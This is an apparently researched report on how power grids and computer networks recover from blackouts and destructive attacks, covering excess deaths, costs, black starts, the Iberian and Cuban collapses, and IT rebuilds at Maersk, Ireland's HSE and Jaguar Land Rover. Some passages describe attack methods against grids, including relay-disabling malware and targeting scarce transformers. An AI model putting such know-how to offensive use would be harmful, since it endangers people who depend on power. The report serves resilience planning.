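Officials usually record only the most obvious blackout deaths. Some people die of carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator run indoors, in a fire started by a candle, or because their home ventilator or oxygen machine loses power. Many more are old or ill and die of ordinary causes because an ambulance came late or a pharmacy was shut. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, which are the total number of deaths minus the number normally expected.

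In New York City, the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 excess deaths, an increase of 28 percent. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and deaths from other causes rose by about 25 percent. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists possible reasons for the excess deaths, including the strain of climbing stairs and walking home when lifts and underground trains have stopped.

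The Iberian blackout lasted only about ten hours and came in mild weather. Officials reported eight deaths, seven of them in Spain. A first study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, but the uncertainty range included zero. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used a more careful model and estimated 167, with a range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half. It found no clear increase in Portugal.

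Over the whole week, the increase in Spain was no longer clear either. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Adding four nearly normal days also makes a brief rise harder to detect.

The effect of a blackout is hard to separate from that of the storm that caused it. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* addresses this by comparing Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma in 2017 with homes that didn't. It reports that residents of homes without power were roughly 25 percent more likely to die within seven days and about 10 percent more likely to die within 30. Because total deaths were still higher after 30 days, the extra deaths in the first week were not all among people who would have died within the month anyway.

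Puerto Rico's government at first reported 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria, which was far too low. A survey by Kishore and colleagues suggested about 4,600 deaths by the end of 2017, with a very wide range of roughly 800 to 8,500. Respondents blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care. Researchers at George Washington University then used death records to estimate 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018, and the government adopted that figure.

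Dividing deaths by person-days of outage makes these events easier to compare. The person-days below are rough calculations. For Texas, they are based on a University of Houston survey in which 69 percent of residents said they had lost power, for an average of 42 hours.

| Event | Person-days without power | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | About 8 million | About 90 | 1.1 |
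| Puerto Rico, 2017 | About 280 million | 2,975 | 1.1 |
| Texas, 2021 | About 31 million | At least 210 | At least 0.7 |
| Spain, 2025 | About 19 million | 167 (28 to 300) | 0.9 (0.1 to 1.6) |

The Texas figure is especially uncertain. FERC and NERC say that more than 4.5 million people lost power, far fewer than the survey implies, which would put the rate above 1.1. The 210 deaths include only known cases, and some had causes other than the loss of power. The Puerto Rico total includes some people killed by wind and floods.

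Still, the rates are strikingly close, at around one death per 100,000 person-days. At that rate, the blackout in GovAI's $100 billion scenario, with 700 million person-days, would kill about 7,000 people. The true number could be considerably higher. In all four events, people could get help from places that still had power, and only Puerto Rico's outage lasted long enough to exhaust most backups. If hospitals across a whole country ran out of diesel in the same week, we would have no good reason to expect the rate to stay that low.

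### Why costs rise faster than duration

The best-known estimate of the economic damage comes from the 2015 scenario by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge in which 93 million Americans lose power. The damage is $243 billion in one version and, according to Insurance Journal, more than $1 trillion in an extreme one. Insurers would pay about $21 billion in the first and $71 billion in the second.

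The $243 billion comes to about $2,600 for each person affected. At GovAI's rate of $143 per person-day, everyone would have to lose power for 18 days to produce that loss, and for about 75 days in the $1 trillion version. But some places in the scenario get their power back within a day, so Lloyd's must be assuming a much higher cost per day of outage.

A similar British scenario in *Integrated Infrastructure* (Kelly, Leverett and colleagues, 2016) helps explain the difference. A hostile state bribes or persuades a disgruntled worker to hide devices in electricity substations in south-east England. The devices cause rolling blackouts until engineers find them, leaving customers without power half the time. The mildest version lasts three weeks and affects 9 million customers, while the most extreme lasts 12 weeks and affects 13 million.

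| | Three weeks | Twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-days without power | About 95 million | About 546 million |
| Losses to industries from the disruption | £11.6 billion | £85.5 billion |
| Total loss to the economy over five years | £49 billion | £442 billion |
| Total loss per customer-day | About £520 | About £810 |

The longer attack causes nearly six times as many customer-days of outage but nine times the total loss. (A customer can be a whole household, so the cost per person would be lower than the cost per customer.) Most of the loss in both versions comes after power returns. Kelly and colleagues assume that people lose confidence and spend less, companies are slow to rebuild their supply chains, and output takes two years to recover to its earlier level even after the three-week attack.

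That assumption is open to some doubt, because after a short blackout people often make the purchases they missed a few days later, and factories work overtime to catch up. Estimates for the 2003 blackout are no higher than about $200 per person-day. The researchers call their scenario a stress test and thought an attack on that scale improbable. Their five-year figures are best treated as what might happen if recovery went badly.

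Each extra day of an outage probably costs more than the one before, at least for the first few weeks. A factory can catch up on two lost days but not on two lost months. A small company may have enough savings to pay its staff for two weeks, then go bankrupt and stay closed after power returns. Workers also move away, as many Puerto Ricans did after Hurricane Maria. Later, the daily cost could level off as people buy generators and find other ways to work.

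Running out of stock also makes losses grow faster than the length of the blackout. Suppose a town loses $1 million a day while its backups last, and $5 million a day once they run out after three days. A four-day blackout costs 3 × 1 + 1 × 5, or $8 million. An eight-day blackout costs 3 × 1 + 5 × 5, or $28 million, which is three and a half times as much for twice the duration. If the town had enough fuel for two more days, the four-day blackout would cost $4 million and the eight-day one $20 million.

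## How is a power grid restarted from nothing?

Most power plants need electricity before they can produce any. A large plant has to run pumps, fans and control computers as it starts up, and it normally draws this power from the grid. CleanTechnica's *From Darkness to Light* (2025) puts the requirement at about 10 percent of capacity for a nuclear plant and 5 to 10 percent for a combined-cycle gas plant, which has both gas and steam turbines. A 1,000 MW plant may therefore need 50 to 100 MW from an outside source.

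After a total blackout, operators can bring in power from a neighbouring grid that still works. If there isn't one, they have to attempt a black start, which means restarting the grid from generators that need no outside electricity. In practice they often do both.

### The steps of a black start

The first generators to restart are usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with diesel starter engines. At a hydroelectric plant, a battery or small diesel generator supplies enough power to open the water gates and magnetise the generator, and falling water then turns the turbine. This starting equipment may sit idle for years, so staff sometimes discover only during a blackout that a battery is flat or a diesel engine won't run.

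Operators then switch on a cranking path, the chain of lines and transformers that leads to a larger plant. They first open the breakers along the route so that no customers connect too early. A high-voltage line with no load behaves like a capacitor and raises the voltage, and a transformer draws a brief surge of current when it is switched on. Either effect can trip the small generator that feeds the path, and the operators then have to start again.

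Once a larger plant is running, operators reconnect customers in blocks. Generators need some demand to run steadily, but too large a block slows them and lowers the grid's frequency. American operators commonly limit each block to 5 percent of running capacity, or 5 MW for an island with 100 MW running. Portuguese operators also began with steps of about 5 MW in 2025, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*. Portugal had lost 5,900 MW of demand, according to Digital Substation. At 5 MW every ten minutes, reconnecting it all would have taken about eight days, so the steps have to grow as more plants join.

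The amount of power a block will draw is hard to predict. Refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners normally switch on and off at different times. After a long blackout, refrigerators are warm and houses are cold or hot, so the appliances all run at once. Engineers call this cold load pickup. Suppose 10,000 homes each have a 2-kilowatt heater that normally runs a third of the time. Together the heaters usually draw about 7 MW, but when the power returns they draw 20 MW. An operator who planned for 7 MW could black out the whole island.

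Rooftop solar panels add to the uncertainty about demand. They disconnect during a blackout and typically reconnect automatically a few minutes after power returns. A suburb might draw 10 MW at first, then only 2 MW once its panels are supplying the other 8. The sudden drop in load makes the generators speed up, and they may trip.

Even a small chance of failure matters when operators have to add many blocks. Britain's grid operator, NESO, assumes in its draft plan that an island will fail to take 5 percent of blocks (NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*). It assumes this share will fall as the generator carries more demand. If the failure rate stayed at 5 percent, operators would have a 36 percent chance of adding 20 blocks in a row without a failure (0.95²⁰). With a 1 percent failure rate, they would have an 82 percent chance.

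When two islands are stable, operators join them to make a stronger one. Before operators close the breaker between them, the islands must have nearly the same voltage and frequency and be at the same point in the cycle. If one runs at 50.0 Hz and the other at 50.1 Hz, their cycles line up only once every ten seconds. Closing the breaker at the wrong moment sends a violent jolt through the generators. In 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by repeatedly disconnecting and reconnecting it out of step.

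Operators must also choose what to reconnect first. Power plants, gas suppliers and telephone exchanges usually come before homes, because the restart depends on them. The priority of data centres is harder to decide. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Resilience Enhancement of Electricity-Computing Interdependency System against Contingency*, modelled a city where hospitals, banks and waterworks need both electricity and computing. When only 30 percent of normal power was available, giving data centres top priority left none for other users, and the city stopped functioning. At 60 percent, the same priority helped, because the other services also had power and could use the computing. The model leaves out data centres' own generators, so it probably overstates how urgently they need grid power in the first day or two.

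### Why the restart is a race

The restart depends on substation batteries, which power the relays and the mechanisms that move the breakers. These batteries typically last from several hours to a few days in a blackout. When one is flat, a crew has to bring a generator to the site before anyone in the control room can operate the substation. These delays slow the restart, so more batteries run out.

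Restarting a grid also requires working telephones, which themselves need power. A control room has to talk to power plants, local network companies and crews on the road, but many mobile masts run out of battery on the first day. A plant may be ready to start but unable to receive the instruction. During the Iberian blackout, the national grid operators' voice systems kept working, but those of some local network companies and power plants failed, which slowed the restoration, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

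### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, a rapid rise in voltage cut off all power in mainland Spain and Portugal within about 90 seconds. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls this blackout the first of its kind in Europe.

The day of the blackout was mild and sunny, and wind and solar supplied about 70 percent of Spain's generation. Spain relied mainly on conventional plants to control voltage, but only ten were available for this, fewer than usual. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, notes that voltage has to be controlled locally, yet few of these plants were in the south-west, where much of the solar power was.

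Shortly after noon, power on the grid began to swing back and forth, first for about five minutes and then for about three. Operators calmed the swings by reconnecting lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting reactors, which are coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. These were standard remedies, but all of them raised the voltage. The first two left less power spread over more lines, and a lightly loaded line raises the voltage because it produces more reactive power than it absorbs.

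At 12:32, the voltage was still within limits but began to climb quickly. Spanish rules required most wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. As large plants cut their output by about 500 MW, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped because of high voltage and disconnected 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW tripped around Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed by 928 MW across several provinces. Each loss further reduced the absorption that had been holding the voltage down.

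Several safeguards might have broken this loop. About 42 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity, which lowers voltage, was disconnected at 12:32, but staff had to switch it on by hand and did not have time. Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Some generators had relays that disconnected them at voltages they were supposed to withstand. Spain also let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, above the usual European limit of 420, which left little room between normal operation and automatic disconnection.

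Frequency then fell, and relays cut off customers as designed. But those customers had been absorbing reactive power too, so cutting them off raised the voltage further. Bialek reports that the panel's analysis suggests the grid would have collapsed even without the cuts. The lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21, which protected the rest of Europe.

Bialek doesn't blame renewable energy itself. Portugal used its larger wind and solar plants to control voltage, and had no voltage problem until the Spanish collapse pulled its grid down. Spain has since begun to let renewable plants control voltage too.

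Restoration started within ten minutes. The times in the table come from ENTSO-E (2025) and, for the last row, from Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | A line from France brings power into northern Spain |
| 13:04 | Spain reconnects to Morocco |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants begin black starts |
| 13:35 | A second French connection comes back, in the east |
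| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two self-starting plants succeed after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | Spain and Portugal reconnect |
| 21:35 | A second line links the two countries |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | 99.95 percent of Spanish demand is back |

Spain's high-voltage grid was fully restored 16 hours after the blackout began. Accounts often give this as the country's recovery time, but the last customers waited longer for power. Seven hours after the collapse, only about a fifth of demand had returned, according to Enlit.

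Many black starts failed, including attempts in Galicia, Cantabria, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. Power Magazine reports difficulties in starting the units, failed telephones, and solar generation that operators could neither see nor control. PAC World reports that Portugal's operator requested its two black starts within ten minutes of the collapse but needed roughly three and a half to five hours to get each island running.

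The connections to France and Morocco greatly sped up the recovery. They gave Spain a steady supply at the right frequency, which let operators start again wherever a local island had failed. Portugal had no such supply for the first six hours, and finished its restoration less than six hours after it reconnected to Spain. A blackout in the western Balkans in June 2024 lasted only three hours, and the investigation also highlighted cooperation between neighbouring operators (Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on Balkans blackout in summer 2024* (2025)).

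Hydropower also helped, since it can start with little outside power and change its output quickly. FAU (2025), a German university, credits gas plants too. The third advantage was that almost nothing had broken, because relays had disconnected the plants before the high voltage could damage them. An attacker who also blacked out France or destroyed equipment would have removed one of these advantages.

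### Why Cuba's grid kept failing

Cuba has had none of the three. Its whole grid collapsed five times between October 2024 and September 2025. It has no power cables to neighbouring countries and little hydropower, and most of its electricity comes from old oil-burning plants that are short of fuel and spare parts.

The first of these collapses began on 18 October 2024, when the country's largest plant, Antonio Guiteras, tripped. The grid was already unable to meet about half of evening demand. Operators used small engines to power local islands and send electricity to the big plants, but the grid failed again several times over the next two days. Reconnecting most of the country took about four days, and a hurricane struck during the work. Other collapses followed a hurricane in November, another failure at Guiteras in December and a substation fault in March 2025.

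A grid with no spare generation is difficult to restart because losing any one plant can bring it down again. Suppose an isolated section of the grid has four plants that can each produce 50 MW, and it supplies 190 MW of demand. If one plant trips, the other three can produce only 150 MW, and the section collapses unless someone cuts 40 MW of demand within seconds. With only 100 MW of demand connected, it would survive the same fault. Cuban operators could have restored power more cautiously, but people had already been without it for days.

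A country recovering from a severe attack might be closer to Cuba's position than to Spain's. Its neighbours might also be without power, and its plants might be damaged or unable to get fuel. Its recovery could be even harder than Cuba's, where the grid failed because of age and weather, since an attacker could watch the repairs and interfere with them.

### Restarting after an attack

In December 2015, hackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened breakers at about 30 substations. They also corrupted the devices that linked substations to the control rooms, wiped computers and flooded a telephone line with calls. Staff could no longer reconnect customers remotely, so crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but the control rooms were still not fully working more than two months later.

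A year later, hackers cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. This time, malware automatically sent commands to the breakers at a transmission substation, and staff again restored power by hand. The malware included a tool for disabling protective relays. Analysts at the security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had expected a quick manual restart and wanted the equipment to be unprotected during it. The tool didn't work, but a similar attack could lead hurried crews to destroy a transformer by reconnecting it without its protection.

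Even on a more automated grid, crews could often reconnect customers by hand, because most large breakers can still be operated on site. But Knake warns that newer systems might not allow manual control at all, and suggests that requiring utilities to practise manual operation every year might be the most valuable step.

Staff numbers are another limit. If a utility has 15 crews and each needs two hours per substation, they can cover 30 substations in four hours. Covering 600 would take more than three days, and by then many of the substations' batteries would be flat. Running the grid by hand afterwards is harder than closing breakers. An operator can phone ten large power plants and ask them to adjust their output, but can't do this with thousands of solar and wind farms. A modern utility could probably restore parts of its network by hand, but it would struggle to run all of it that way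 for weeks.

After an attack, operators can't assume that their screens are correct. A relay may have new settings, or a computer may report that a breaker is open when it is closed. Engineers need to check equipment before they rely on it, and the batteries keep draining while they do. If the attacker still has access, the grid may go down again as it recovers, and a restart that takes 16 hours can't finish if the attacker can undo it every ten hours.

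DARPA, the US military's research agency, worked on this problem between 2016 and 2020 in a programme called RADICS. It aimed to help utilities restore power within a week of an attack too severe for them to handle alone. Researchers built a small grid with real substations on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. Utility engineers tried to restart it while a team of friendly hackers attacked it.

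In the November 2018 exercise, the scenario was that the grid had been dead for a month, so the crews could not count on charged batteries. They had to build a cranking path from a generator and keep electricity flowing to a building that represented an essential national facility. They got power through, but the attacks set them back. The crews needed sensors separate from the utility's computers to see what was really happening on the lines, and an emergency communications network that the attackers did not control. Researchers developed tools for both.

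The exercises are good evidence that skilled people can restart a few substations under attack. They are weaker evidence that the one-week goal can be met, because a real region has hundreds of substations and its utilities would not have researchers standing by with new equipment.

### When transformers are destroyed

A large transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers usually build each one to order. In 2025, American buyers commonly waited two to four years for one. Relays and simple mechanical devices would make it hard to destroy many transformers with software alone, but bullets, bombs and missiles can do it. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The utility avoided a blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took almost a month.

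Losing a few well-chosen transformers could be much worse. Knake cites a scenario in which disrupting just nine causes widespread outages. To see how much spares help, suppose a city of one million people loses a fifth of its supply and shares the rest through rotating blackouts. Waiting two years for new transformers would mean 0.2 × 730 × 1 million, or 146 million person-days of outage. Installing spares in two weeks would reduce that to 2.8 million. Engineers would usually find some way to reroute power during a two-year wait, so the real difference would be smaller, but still large.

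Transformers can be replaced quickly. In 2012, an American government project moved a specially designed spare from St Louis to Houston in three parts and had it working in less than a week. Russia has attacked Ukraine's substations with missiles and drones since 2022, and engineers have kept much of the grid going with stored spares, donated equipment and rationing. Many foreign transformers were of little use there because parts of Ukraine's grid run at voltages that are uncommon in the rest of Europe. A spare has to suit the grid it is meant for and be kept where trucks or trains can reach it.

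### Which preparations have the best evidence?

**Testing self-starting units** has strong support from past failures. When South Australia lost all its power in September 2016, both units contracted to restart the grid failed to do so, and operators relied on a connection to the neighbouring state of Victoria. The blackout lasted about eight hours, according to AEMC's *Reliability Panel delivers final recommendations to strengthen system restart preparedness*. Many of Texas's self-starting units also had trouble in the freeze of February 2021. After the Iberian failures, the European panel recommended realistic tests at least every three years. Tests are cheap compared with new power plants, but they need to cover more than starting the engine, because the South Australian and Iberian restarts also failed at later stages, when operators tried to energise other equipment or keep an island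 stable.

**Independent communications** are almost as important, because failed telephones slowed the Iberian restart. The panel recommended voice and data links that can run for at least 24 hours without public networks. Twenty-four hours would have covered the Iberian restart but not Cuba's first one. A country preparing for attacks would want several days, and a system separate enough that hackers who break into the utility's network can't also listen to its calls.

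**Microgrids** are small networks that can disconnect from the main grid and run on their own generation. Princeton University did this during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and a microgrid in Sendai kept supplying a hospital after Japan's 2011 earthquake. Both used gas-fired generators, so they depended on the gas supply. A microgrid protects the people connected to it from the first minute of a blackout, so it suits a hospital or waterworks. It does less for everyone else unless its owner has agreed on and practised a way to help restart the wider grid. Ordinary rooftop solar doesn't work as a microgrid because most panels have inverters that need an outside signal, so they shut down with the grid even in full sun.

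**Grid-forming batteries** have inverters that create this signal themselves. In 2017, a Californian utility used a 33-MW battery to start a 44-MW gas turbine with no other supply. In 2020, engineers in Scotland used a wind farm with similar controls to re-energise part of the local grid. These trials show that the technology works on a small scale, but nobody has used it to restart a whole country's grid. A battery that is empty when the blackout starts can't help, so operators have to pay owners to keep some charge in reserve.

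Spare transformers are a lower priority for a purely digital attack, since the Iberian grid needed none to restart, but they are among the top priorities for an attack with weapons. Tests and telephones help in both cases.

### Will Britain meet its new standard?

Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, has a legal duty to prepare for a national blackout. By 31 December 2026, it must be able to restore 60 percent of demand in each of seven regions within 24 hours, and all demand within five days. Britain has never had such a blackout, so NESO is judging its readiness with a computer model, tests of individual plants and exercises.

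The model assumes that operators can carry out 12 local restart plans at once. The first customers reconnect two and a half hours after NESO confirms the blackout, and further blocks of demand follow every ten minutes. This leaves 21.5 hours, or 129 ten-minute steps, before the 24-hour deadline. If each plan adds one block per step, the total is about 1,550 blocks. To restore 60 percent of a national demand of 40,000 MW, the blocks would have to average about 16 MW, which seems feasible once the islands have grown.

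If the interval between blocks were 20 minutes instead of ten, the average block would have to be twice as large. NESO estimates that the ten-minute interval improves restoration times by about a third compared with existing capability. All the local network companies told NESO they were confident of achieving it, but the rule that would require them to switch quickly enough is late. NESO had hoped to have the rule in force before the deadline. According to NESO's *GC0186* (2026), a consultation from September, the final proposal will not reach the regulator, Ofgem, until May 2027. NESO describes having the rule by the end of 2026 as ideal but "not critical".

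The power plants are further along. By the 2025 round of reports, the owners of 60,000 of the 72,000 MW covered by NESO's agreements had confirmed that their plants would be able to run through 72 hours without outside power by the deadline, which NESO says is enough to meet the standard. NESO had also completed 13 restart tests, one of which energised several parts of the network and brought in a second generator.

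NESO will therefore probably be able to declare that it has met the standard on time. It is less certain that Britain could actually restore 60 percent of demand in a day. In the model, each generating set has a 2 percent chance of failure, which looks optimistic after the Iberian restart. Both of Portugal's self-starting plants failed at first, and local attempts to restore power collapsed in at least six parts of Spain. Britain would have cables to its neighbours, but these carry direct current, and not all of them can supply a dead grid. NESO rates the risk that its assumptions are inaccurate at four out of five for both likelihood and impact, the highest combined score on its list of risks.

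If the first blocks came two hours late, operators would lose only 12 of their 129 steps. Repeated collapses or slow switching would do far more harm. So would a cyberattack, because the ten-minute interval between steps depends on operators trusting their screens and controlling breakers remotely.

Another weakness of the five-day target is that control systems and most power plants are preparing for only 72 hours without outside supply, while the standard allows 120 hours to reconnect the last customers. Operators can reduce this gap by reconnecting plants and control sites long before homes. But any plant still disconnected after three days may need a diesel delivery before it can help, when most of the country's fuel depots and telephones could also be out of action.

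## How are computer systems rebuilt after a destructive attack?

After a destructive attack, staff usually wipe the damaged computers and reinstall everything, because they can't be sure that removing malware file by file would get all of it. They have to restore the computers in a particular order, since most need others to be running first.

### The order of a rebuild

Kott and Linkov list the basic steps as identifying the compromise, isolating it, cleaning equipment, reinstalling software and restoring data from backups. In a large organisation, the order is roughly as follows:

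1. **Isolate the network.** Staff disconnect it from the internet and switch machines off, which stops the malware spreading and locks the attacker out.
2. **Find clean backups.** They look for copies that the attacker could not reach, and check them on a separate network.
3. **Restore the login and naming systems.** Most large organisations use Microsoft's Active Directory, a database of users and computers that decides who can log in to what. It often also runs the organisation's internal DNS.
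4. **Rebuild the servers**, beginning with those that other servers need.
5. **Rebuild personal machines.** A laptop is of little use until its owner can log in and reach a server.
6. **Reconnect partners.** Suppliers, banks and customers will want evidence that the network is safe.

A backup can contain the attackers' malware as well as the organisation's data. In the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, the attackers broke in 57 days before they launched their ransomware. An organisation that kept only 30 days of backups would have had no copy from before the break-in. Staff can get around this by installing programs from the manufacturers' original copies and restoring only the data from the backup, since data such as a list of invoices is much less likely than a program to contain malware.

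The login directory needs the most care. *Detecting and Mitigating AD Compromises*, official guidance, explains that anyone who controls Active Directory gains privileged access to every system and user it manages. If a restored directory still contains even one administrator account the attacker created, the attacker can take over the rebuilt network. Staff therefore have to check the accounts and change the important passwords and keys before letting other machines join.

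### When the repair needs the broken system

A rebuild stalls if two systems each need the other to start. For example, the backup software may admit only users the directory has approved, while the only copy of the directory is in the backup. Recovery instructions are often stored on a shared drive, and passwords are often kept in a program that runs on one of the dead servers. After the faulty CrowdStrike update, some technicians couldn't get the keys to unlock encrypted disks because the computers that stored the keys had crashed too.

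In 2017, the NotPetya malware destroyed most of the Windows computers at the shipping company Maersk. Some of Maersk's backups survived, but the index to them was on an infected server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), which reports a talk by Maersk's former security chief, Adam Banks. The office telephones ran over the same network, so Banks had his assistant write phone numbers on a sheet of paper.

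Engineers can look for circular dependencies in advance by listing what each system needs before it can start. If A needs B, B needs C and C needs A, no order of repair will work. The organization has to keep a substitute for one of them that works without the others, such as a printed password in a safe or a copy of the user directory on a disconnected computer. A good test is to have a team try to restore one important system using only blank machines and these backups.

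### Four recoveries

The table compares two ransomware attacks, one attack with data-wiping malware and one accidental fire. It counts days from each event or, for Jaguar Land Rover, from the event's announcement.

| | What stopped | An early milestone | Full or nearly full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maersk, 2017** | More than 40,000 computers and at least 3,000 servers | Login directory restored after 9 days | About 3 months |
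| **Irish health service, 2021** | All its IT systems | About half of applications restored after 31 days | 130 days |
| **Jaguar Land Rover, 2025** | All its systems worldwide | First factories restarted after 36 days | About 10 weeks |
| **South Korean government, 2025** | 709 systems | About half restored after three and a half weeks | About 3 months |

### Maersk and the surviving directory

The NotPetya malware entered Maersk's network through its office in Odessa and did most of its damage within seven minutes, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen headquarters still worked. Microsoft found a way to break the encryption, but only one device at a time, so Maersk decided to rebuild its systems instead.

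Maersk kept many copies of its login directory on servers that constantly updated each other. This protects a company if one server breaks, but NotPetya reached the copies through the network that connected them. One copy survived in Lagos, Nigeria, because a power cut had taken it offline. An administrator there removed the hard drive, and Maersk sent its corporate jet to collect it. Banks thinks this saved as much as four weeks.

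Maersk still took nine days to restore its directory. Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief the next year, told a conference that companies should aim to do this within 24 hours, because they can't repair anything else without the directory.

Accounts of the full recovery differ because they cover different stages. Maersk's chairman said the company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, CIO Dive reported. Deloitte, one of the contractors, says it took five weeks to rebuild the core systems and more than 60,000 laptops. Banks says the business was not fully back online for three months.

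The directory held up Maersk's recovery at first, and the applications did later. Powell said more than 1,000 applications were beyond recovery. The number of computers probably wasn't the main obstacle. If 200 technicians each set up 25 machines a day, they can rebuild 50,000 in ten days. Maersk had 2,000 technology staff of its own and brought in 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM. It also taught sales and support staff to set up PCs, which left the specialists free for harder work.

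A shortage of USB sticks also complicated Maersk's recovery. The company planned to use them to send the clean software to its offices, but no shop had enough. It had to send the files over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte, whose local offices copied them onto sticks.

### Ireland and the decryption key

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services. On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted much of its network, and the HSE switched off the rest to contain the attack. Six days later, the attackers posted a key that would unlock the files, although the government had refused to pay.

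The decryption key made recovery possible, but the work was slow because unlocking a server's files does not remove the intruder's tools. Staff also had to clean each machine, then restore and test its applications. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the official review, found that staff had decrypted about 47 percent of servers by 14 June and all of them by 21 September. By then, 1,075 of 1,087 applications were working again.

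The HSE had about 4,500 servers. If the percentages apply to all of them, staff decrypted nearly 90 a day in the first few weeks after receiving the key and about 24 a day after that. The HSE recovered its directory within days, so the directory was not the bottleneck.

A small IT staff and poor preparation slowed the work. The HSE had about 350 IT staff for 70,000 devices, though contractors and the armed forces helped. It had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so teams couldn't start with the most important ones. Over 30,000 of its workstations ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped supporting.

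The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) compares the 130 days the HSE took to restore service with an average of 70. PwC thinks recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the decryption key, and that the HSE would have lost a lot of data, because it copied its backups to offline tape only occasionally. The attack was also fairly simple, and malware that spread by itself or deliberately destroyed data could have done much more harm.

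While the computers were down, hospitals gave some patients temporary record numbers and wrote their notes on paper. All the servers were working again in September, but in December staff were still matching these numbers and notes with the original records.

### Jaguar Land Rover and its suppliers

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker, announced on 2 September 2025 that it had shut down all its systems because of a cyberattack. According to JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), by 25 September the company had increased its capacity to process invoices, restarted the system it used to sell vehicles, and begun bringing its spare parts centre back to full operation. JLR put these systems ahead of its production lines because they paid suppliers, brought in cash and kept customers' cars on the road.

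Some suppliers needed money before JLR's computers were ready, so the company set up a manual payment system for them. It also introduced a scheme that paid qualifying suppliers up to 120 days early (JLR, 2025). A factory with repaired computers still can't build cars if the company that makes its seats has gone bankrupt. The engine and battery plants restarted on 8 October, along with the shops that press, weld and paint car bodies, and vehicle assembly followed.

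Output returned to normal only by mid-November, according to JLR (2026). Restarting the first factories took about five weeks, and returning production to normal took about another five. JLR has not said which computer system delayed the recovery longest, but the second stage depended heavily on parts, suppliers and workers as well as software.

The company also had to verify its employees' identities. Palmer (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that Ashish Shrestha, its security chief at the time, wanted more than 30,000 employees to reset their passwords in person. An attacker who can read a company's email can intercept a reset link, but would find it much harder to show up in person with an employee's identity card. At five minutes each, 30,000 resets take 2,500 hours, or about a week for 60 people.

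The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), which rates the severity of cyberattacks in Britain, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Most of the cost was lost production at JLR and its suppliers. JLR (2025) put its own cyber-related costs for the quarter to September at £196 million, about a tenth of the total. Over ten weeks, the total averages about £27 million a day, so such a company can justify spending heavily to recover even a few days sooner.

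*A US$2.5bil whodunit* (The Star, 2026) reports that a loose group of criminals first took credit for the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, but investigators now see Russian involvement. Experts also point to the unusual ransomware, the timing and the efforts to hide who was responsible, according to *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026). If the purpose was disruption, paying a ransom might not have restored the systems.

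### South Korea and the missing second copy

On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery caught fire in a government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving the backup power supply. The fire directly hit 96 systems, and officials shut down hundreds more to keep them from overheating. Citizens lost access to online government services, and the postal bank stopped working.

Officials at first had to plan the repair without a reliable list of what was broken. They said that 647 systems were down, but almost two weeks later they recovered the inventory program and found that the number was 709.

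The recovery started slowly, with about 27 percent of the systems working after 13 days and about half after three and a half weeks. By mid-November all but 16 were back, and the last ones, which had to move to another data centre, returned at the end of December. If systems came back at a steady rate between these dates, the average outage was about 25 days per system, much less than the three months the full recovery took. But this average gives every system equal weight, so a little-used website counts as much as the postal bank.

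The fire also destroyed G-Drive, the online storage where more than 100,000 civil servants kept their work. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup elsewhere, because officials had considered it too large to copy. The government had told staff to keep their files there rather than on their own computers. Staff recovered some documents from email, personal machines and other government systems, but had no complete copy of the rest.

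Modern tape cartridges hold 18 terabytes each, so 48 of them could have stored everything on G-Drive. The government would also have needed tape drives, staff and regular updates, but the volume of data did not justify having no backup. Without one, no number of technicians could have restored the missing files.

### When everyone needs the same technicians

Maersk could get help from around the world because most other companies were unharmed. Powell thought NotPetya had damaged about 600 companies. Some of the cloud engineers who helped were on loan from businesses the attack had missed.

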